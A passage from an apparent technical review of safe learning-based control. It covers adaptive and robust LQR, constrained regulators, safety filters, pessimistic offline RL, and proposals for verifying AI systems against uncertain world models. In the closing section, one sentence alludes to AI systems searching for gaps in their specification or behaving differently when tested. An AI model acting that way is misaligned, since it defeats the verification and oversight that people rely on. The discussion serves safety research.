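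The learner might avoid the linear term by also estimating A∗ and B∗ from scratch in the background, and switching to that estimate once its confidence set is smaller than the known bound on δ. Lee and colleagues leave this idea to future work. It relies on the larger model class containing the true system, so the system must be linear with a fully observed state, as their theorems also assume. With a hidden delay or a nonlinear plant, the from-scratch model would be wrong too.

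### Limiting the gain of the learning loop

Rohrs and colleagues had found an infinite gain inside adaptive controllers. Rantzer (2020), in *Minimax Adaptive Control for a Finite Set of Linear Systems*, instead designs the controller so that the gain of the whole loop, including its learning, stays finite. He treats control as a game in which an opponent chooses both the disturbances and the true model from a finite list. Starting from the zero state, the controller must guarantee that

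sum of (xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ) ≤ γ² × sum of ‖wₜ‖²

for every model on the list and every disturbance. By the small-gain argument, the loop then also tolerates unmodelled dynamics that feed back a disturbance smaller than 1/γ times the weighted size of the state and input. These dynamics may be nonlinear or have infinitely many states, as a pure delay in continuous time does.

The resulting controller is close to certainty equivalence. At each step it picks the model on the list with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors so far and uses the gain designed for that model. The gain comes from H-infinity control rather than LQR, and an additional set of matrix inequalities limits the harm from temporarily using the wrong gain. Unlike most learning methods for LQR, this method doesn't need an initial stabilising controller.

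Rantzer applies it to a double integrator (a mass that the input pushes, with only its position measured) for which the engineer doesn't know the sign of the input's effect. No linear controller can stabilise both possibilities, but his adaptive controller does with γ = 19, so it tolerates unmodelled effects of up to about 5%. When the sign changed after 10 steps in a simulation, the controller took longer to adapt than at the start, because it still counted the earlier data, which fit the old model better. His method for computing the controller may not find the smallest possible γ, in which case the certified tolerance is lower than it could be.

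A finite list is a serious restriction. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) extends the approach to a continuous set of possible vectors B for systems with one input and a known A. When the data do not yet determine the direction of the input's effect, the controller randomises its input to learn more. Once it has enough data, it becomes a deterministic certainty-equivalent controller. In a simulation of an unstable system with two states, the controller did nothing for three steps because exploration was not yet worthwhile, then randomised a single input and quickly learned B. Rantzer lists an unknown A and multiple inputs as the next problems.

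Researchers are also trying to prove that ordinary certainty-equivalent controllers tolerate unmodelled dynamics. *Linear Quadratic Dual Control* (2023) takes what it calls first steps towards such a proof. For a class of nonlinear systems, *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves that a certainty-equivalent controller based on least squares remains stable as long as the unmodelled part is below a threshold δ₀, which depends on both the plant and the model. A larger neural network may leave a smaller part of the plant unmodelled, but it can also be more sensitive to small changes, which lowers δ₀ and makes the loop less tolerant of the misspecification that remains.

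### Choosing experiments for the purpose of control

Researchers in identification for control, among them Michel Gevers and Håkan Hjalmarsson, accept that the model will be wrong and choose experiments that make it accurate where the controller needs accuracy. A simple model cannot fit a complicated plant at every frequency and for every kind of input, and the experiments determine which behaviour it fits best. The task-optimal experiments of Wagenmaker and colleagues serve a related purpose, but they reduce sampling error when the model class is correct. When the class is wrong, the experiments also determine where the model stays inaccurate however much data is collected.

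The system with 30% of its input arriving late shows the benefit of refitting. A model fitted to data from random inputs leads to a gain of −0.736 and an excess cost of 0.104. If the engineer then runs this controller with very little added noise and refits the model, the excess falls to 0.035. The new estimate of a, 0.912, is further from the system's actual coefficient of 1 than the first estimate was, but it gives a better controller because it accounts for how late inputs affect the state under feedback. Repeating the procedure barely changes the gain. The best fixed gain has an excess cost of 0.032, so most of the remaining excess comes from using a controller that ignores the previous input.

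This procedure needs an initial controller that is safe to run. It would fail at the first step on the system with a = 1.5, where the first plug-in gain is unstable. The engineer could start with a more cautious gain, but would need some knowledge of the delay to choose it. The engineer still has to add noise to the input, and the refitted model may poorly predict how the plant would behave under a very different controller.

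## Whether a conservative model makes a system safe

A robust certificate proves that the controller stabilizes every model in a set, or keeps its cost below a bound for all of them. As the previous section showed, the set may not contain the real system. Even when it does, stability and a bounded cost may not be what the engineer means by safety.

### Three meanings of safety

"Safe" can mean that a controller's average cost is finite, that its cost is low even on the worst plausible model, or that it never lets the system cross a limit, such as a maximum temperature or the edge of a lane.

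A controller can have some of these properties without the others, even in the one-state system with A∗, B∗, Q, R and σ equal to 1. If A∗ is really 1.6, as in the earlier comparison, the plug-in gain of −0.618 is stabilising, but its cost is about twelve times that of the robust gain of −1. With A∗ = 1, both gains have low cost, but neither always keeps the state below a limit of 4. The state exceeds 4 about once in 9,000 steps under the plug-in gain and about once in 32,000 under the robust one. No controller can rule this out, because Gaussian noise is unbounded and arrives after the controller has acted.

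The robust gain is conservative about model error, but it is also less safe than the plug-in gain if the limit is on the input. It reacts more strongly to every disturbance, so its input exceeds 2.5 about 67 times as often.

Schoellig and colleagues define safety as satisfying limits at all future times, not just now. Suppose the state follows xₜ₊₁ = 1.5xₜ + uₜ without noise, the input must stay between −1 and 1, and the state must stay between −4 and 4. At x = 3 the state is within its limits, but even with the strongest correction, u = −1, it rises to 3.5 and then to 4.25. The controller can keep the state within its limits only if it starts between −2 and 2. That range is control invariant, meaning that from every point in it some permitted input keeps the state inside.

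### A limit in place of a minimum

The ε² guarantee for certainty equivalence relies on the cost being smooth and having its minimum inside the permitted range, so the argument fails at a hard limit.

As an illustration, take a system that starts at state 1 and moves to a + u, with no noise. The engineer wants the next state as high as possible, but not above 10. The estimate â has a normally distributed error with standard error 1/√N. The plug-in action is u = 10 − â, which takes the system to

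10 + (a − â)

and crosses the limit whenever â is too low. That happens half the time for every N. More data make the overshoot smaller but no less frequent. If the engineer aims 1.645 standard errors below the limit, the chance of crossing falls to 5%, at the price of ending up short of 10 by that margin on average.

| Experiments | Plug-in action crosses | Average shortfall with the 5% margin | Plug-in loss if 10 is a target, with squared error as the cost |
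|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 2,500 | 50% | 0.033 | 0.0004 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.016 | 0.0001 |

The shortfall shrinks as 1/√N and the squared loss as 1/N. Here the margin itself causes the slower rate, whereas for ordinary LQR the slower rate came from a loose proof.

The margin matters only because the best action lies at the limit. If the engineer's target were 9, the plug-in action would cross the limit of 10 only if the estimate were off by more than 1, which is ten standard errors with 100 experiments.

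Averaging over models can also produce a margin, without worst-case reasoning, provided the objective includes the harm. Suppose the engineer's reward is the next state, minus a penalty of 10 for crossing the limit, and they maximise its average over the plausible values of a. With a standard error of 0.1, the best margin is 0.27, or 2.7 standard errors, and the chance of crossing is 0.33%. With a standard error of 0.01, the best margin is 0.035, or 3.5 standard errors. An engineer who learns more should therefore move closer to the limit, but the margin should shrink proportionally less than the error. Certainty equivalence fails here because it replaces the distribution of a with a single number before the penalty can have any effect.

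### The regulator with limits on state and input

*Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Tu and colleagues, 2018) adds hard limits on the state and input to LQR. It assumes that every entry of the disturbance stays within a known bound. The controller minimises the average cost, but must keep the state and input within their limits for every disturbance sequence within that bound.

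As in the earlier robust design, the unknowns are the responses of the state and input to past disturbances. The largest state that bounded disturbances can produce is the bound times the sum of the state's absolute responses. In the one-state system with disturbances between −1 and 1, this maximum is 1.618 under the plug-in gain when the state starts from zero.

Model error adds to the disturbance and widens this range. If the error in Â can be up to 0.1, the range under the same gain grows to 1.93. Dean and colleagues include an allowance for this error in the convex design problem. They prove that, if the error bounds are right, any controller that solves the problem stabilises the true system and keeps it within its limits. The engineer needs an initial estimate and error bounds before the first experiment, and they point out that no safety guarantee is possible without them.

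Their bound on the loss of performance contains a separate term for the limits. In the notation of the earlier robust guarantee, the relative excess in the square root of the cost is at most

4√2 (1 + M) ζ + M

where ζ is proportional to the estimation error. M is the relative increase in cost when the best controller for the true system has to meet tighter limits, with the tightening set by the estimation error. If that controller has room to spare, M is zero once the error is small enough. If the best controller runs right up to a limit, M is positive for any error at all.

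In the one-state system with a limit of 1.2 on the state and a known model, the best fixed gain is −0.833, and its cost is 1.743 times the noise variance. If the estimate is right but the engineer has to allow for an error of 0.1, the gain must be −0.933, and the cost rises by 0.137. Allowing for an error of 0.01 raises it by 0.011, and for 0.001 by 0.0011. The increase is proportional to the error, as in the one-step example. Without the limit, an actual error of 0.01 in the plug-in design would raise the cost by only about 0.0002. But if the engineer ignores the error and uses the plug-in gain for the limit of 1.2, the worst disturbances will push the state past the limit whenever Â is too low. Once the error bound exceeds 0.167, no fixed gain can guarantee that the state stays within the limit.

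In a simulated double integrator, Dean and colleagues found that M hardly mattered except as a condition for a solution to exist. The problem behind M had no solution for errors of 0.05 or more, but for errors of 0.03 or less the tightened controller was close to optimal. But the example's limits are wide relative to its noise, so it is weak evidence about systems that operate close to a limit.

### Exploring inside the limits

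Limits also slow learning. To identify the model while the system runs, Dean and colleagues add bounded random inputs to those of a safe controller. The controller treats these additions as a further disturbance. In the one-state system with an error bound of 0.1 on Â, a limit of 1.2 allows random inputs of at most 0.08, while a limit of 2 allows 0.8. Their bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to the size of these inputs, so the tighter limit requires about 100 times as many steps for the same accuracy. As the estimate improves, larger inputs become possible. With an error bound of 0.01, the tighter limit allows inputs of up to 0.19.

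For a controller that learns while it operates, a loss proportional to the error also raises the regret, from order √T to order T^(2/3) in the earlier calculation. Until recently, T^(2/3) was the best known rate under hard limits. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (2021) obtains this rate, measuring regret against the best safe linear controller.

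In *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Schiffer and Janson (2025) achieve √T regret for systems with one state and one input. They limit the expected next state, a∗xₜ + b∗uₜ, because no controller can guarantee a limit on the state itself under Gaussian noise. Their benchmark is a truncated linear controller, which applies linear feedback unless that would take the expected next state past the limit, in which case it sets the expected next state to the limit.

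When the limit affects the best controller, truncation helps the learner estimate both a and b without adding noise, because it breaks the fixed proportion between state and input every time the controller reaches the limit. The error then shrinks like 1/√t, and a safety margin of that size adds a total loss of about √T. When the limit rarely matters, the loss is close to quadratic, which again gives √T. Schiffer and Janson use a certainty-equivalence approach for the controller, but allow the learner to take only actions it knows to be safe for the true dynamics.

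Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, obtain √T regret with any number of states. Their limits are chance constraints, which must hold with probability at least 1 − δ at each step. For a Gaussian quantity with mean zero, a chance constraint amounts to a limit on its variance. If the state must stay below 4 with probability at least 95%, its standard deviation can be at most 4/1.645 ≈ 2.43. This is a weaker kind of safety, since it permits about 50 crossings in 1,000 steps.

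The algorithm first looks for the joint covariance of state and input that would give the lowest cost under the most favourable plausible model. It then mixes this optimistic covariance with that of a known safe controller, giving the optimistic one as much weight as it can while still verifying the limits under pessimistic assumptions about the uncertain model. The margin depends only on uncertainty in directions that the system visits, and visiting them reduces that uncertainty.

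This algorithm requires a controller that is already stable and meets the limits with some margin. Hutchinson and colleagues note that it is an open question whether plain certainty equivalence could achieve √T regret in this setting.

### Safety filters

An engineer can also separate the two tasks completely. One controller, designed for performance, proposes an input, and a safety filter checks it and changes it only if necessary. Schoellig and colleagues describe three types:

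- Reachability filters compute, on a grid, the largest set of states from which the controller can respect the limits forever. The computation grows exponentially with the number of states.
- Barrier-function filters use a function b(x) that is positive inside a safe set, and choose the nearest input that keeps b from falling too fast. A simple version allows b to shrink by at most half per step, so it never becomes negative. Such a function is cheap to use but often hard to find, and it usually covers only part of the largest safe set.
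- Predictive filters look for a sequence of backup inputs that leads from the next state into a small set already known to be safe. If a sequence exists for the proposed input, the filter lets the input through.

A filter depends on its model too. In the system xₜ₊₁ = 1.5xₜ + uₜ with inputs between −1 and 1, the safe range is −2 to 2. If the true coefficient is 1.6, the safe range shrinks to −1.67 to 1.67. A filter built for 1.5 would still allow the state to reach 1.9. From there, the state passes the limit of 4 within five steps whatever the controller does. A filter that covers every coefficient from 1.4 to 1.6 keeps the state within 1.67. But if the true coefficient is 1.4, the safe range extends to 2.5 in each direction, and the filter excludes a third of it.

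For unknown linear systems with Gaussian or similar noise, some filters use the estimated dynamics and noise covariance to keep the system within its limits with high probability. Schoellig and colleagues stress that stability guarantees are valid only under the assumptions made about the system and its uncertainty, and the same is true of a filter's guarantee.

If the uncertainty is large, a filter or constrained controller may find no input that meets the constraints under every plausible model. Engineers then often use soft constraints, which allow violations but penalize them in the objective. In convex problems, a large enough linear penalty prevents violations whenever the hard limits can be met. Another option, common in reinforcement learning, is to limit expected violations over time, but a system can stay within that limit and still have a catastrophic violation.

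### Pessimism about data that nobody collected

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the dispute between certainty equivalence and robust synthesis. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm must choose a policy using only a fixed set of records, such as a hospital's treatment histories. A greedy algorithm picks the policy with the highest estimated value. A pessimistic algorithm subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate, then picks the policy with the highest result.

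A simple example shows why the penalty can help. A dataset contains 10,000 trials of one treatment, whose true value is 0.6, and four trials of each of 100 other treatments, which all have a true value of 0.3. Individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of the 100 four-trial estimates is typically about 0.93, so the greedy algorithm almost always picks one of the inferior treatments. A pessimistic algorithm that subtracts 3.9 standard errors from each estimate almost always picks the well-tested treatment.

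If the penalties are large enough to cover every estimation error, each penalised estimate is below the true value. The policy with the highest penalised estimate is therefore worth at least as much as the best policy's penalised estimate. That estimate is below the best policy's true value by at most twice that policy's penalty, so the loss depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey, contrasts this with guarantees for greedy methods that require good data on every policy.

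Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove that for a class of problems with linear structure, a pessimistic algorithm matches the information-theoretic lower bound up to factors of the dimension and the time horizon. They conclude that, in this sense, no other policy learned from the same dataset can do better.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dispute the conclusion that pessimism is therefore the best choice. They study the case of separate options, as in the treatment example, and consider all rules that maximise

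estimated value + α/√n

where n is the number of trials of that option. A negative α is pessimistic, zero is greedy and a positive α is optimistic. For every α within a certain range around zero, the worst-case loss is the best possible up to a logarithmic factor. The least-tested option determines this worst case, and no rule can make up for the missing trials.

Which rule does better on a problem depends on which treatments have been well tested. If the well-tested treatment is worth 0.3 and the 100 others 0.6, the greedy rule almost always obtains 0.6, while the pessimistic rule picks the well-tested one about 65% of the time. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem. For any rule, there is a problem on which some other rule, itself nearly optimal in the worst case, has an arbitrarily smaller loss as the data grow.

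They still find two reasons to prefer pessimism. First, when there are many options and a random subset of them is well tested, the bound on loss is almost always lower for pessimism than for optimism. With only two options, each has the lower bound about half the time, and their simulations show the same pattern. Second, pessimism is nearly optimal, unlike greedy and optimistic rules, if the loss on each problem is divided by the difficulty of predicting the best option's value. This criterion gives less weight to a large loss when the best option is poorly tested, so it suits records left by competent operators, who mostly tried good options.

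*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) shows that if policies are scored by their average loss over a prior distribution, the greedy policy, which maximises expected reward given the data, beats every alternative, including pessimistic ones. This follows almost directly from the definition of the score and requires the prior to be right.

A conservative method can maximise the worst-case value or minimise the worst-case regret, and these criteria can favour different options. Suppose the data place the value of option A between 0.4 and 0.5 and that of option B between 0.3 and 1. A has the better worst-case value, 0.4 against 0.3, but choosing A could forgo as much as 0.6, while choosing B could forgo at most 0.2. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* makes the same distinction between maximising return and minimising regret. Fujinami and colleagues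 faced this choice too, and minimised the worst-case gap rather than the worst-case cost.

The case for pessimism in offline learning applies only partly to LQR. Random test inputs excite every direction of a controllable system, and one fitted model predicts the cost of every gain, so the data aren't divided among separate options as they are when 100 options get four trials each. The two problems become more alike if the experiments excite some direction poorly.

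Offline pessimism provides a different kind of safety. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) recommends it for healthcare, where an optimistic algorithm might favour treatments that only seem effective in limited data. But pessimism steers the policy towards treatments that the records cover well, which protects patients only if the recorded practice was acceptable. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the policy also avoids poorly covered choices even if their true value is high.

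### Verifying AI systems against an uncertain world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to give AI systems guarantees like those that robust control provides for a controller. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the outside world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The world model should represent its own uncertainty, much as a confidence set does.

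*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies one way to use that uncertainty. Before the system acts, the method searches for a hypothesis about the world that is plausible given the data and assigns a high probability to harm. Under the paper's assumptions, this yields a bound on the true probability of harm, and a guardrail can block the action if the bound is too high. This resembles a robust design that evaluates each action on the worst model in a set.

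The linear results support one premise of these proposals, that an optimiser working right up to a limit needs a margin for model error. In the one-step example, more data never made the plug-in action reliable, and a tiny model error can make an LQG controller unstable. The linear results also show that an engineer can sometimes use finite data to construct a proof that covers every plausible model.

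Explicit uncertainty does not guarantee that a world model is trustworthy. In the previous section's example of the late actuator, the robust design had a valid proof for every model in its set, but it still failed because the real system was outside that set. Widening the set doesn't always help, because the designer may then find no acceptable controller. For the systems that are exponentially hard to learn, even an ideal verifier could not make up for the missing data.

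The linear results can't test much of the proposal. In LQR the engineer writes down the cost and the limits, whereas an acceptable effect on people is hard to specify. A linear system doesn't search for gaps in its specification or change its behaviour because someone is testing it. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that the required world models are feasible and argues that proofs can at best cover approximations of how a system behaves in the physical world.

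A supporter can reply that a proof about an approximate model is still useful if the engineer knows how far off the model can be. Small-gain bounds work this way, but they rely on outside knowledge of the error. Suppose a verifier shows that the probability of harm is at most 0.1% if the world model is adequate, and there is a 10% chance that it isn't. The overall bound is then only about 10%. Lowering the verifier's bound to 0.01% would hardly change that figure, but testing the world model might.
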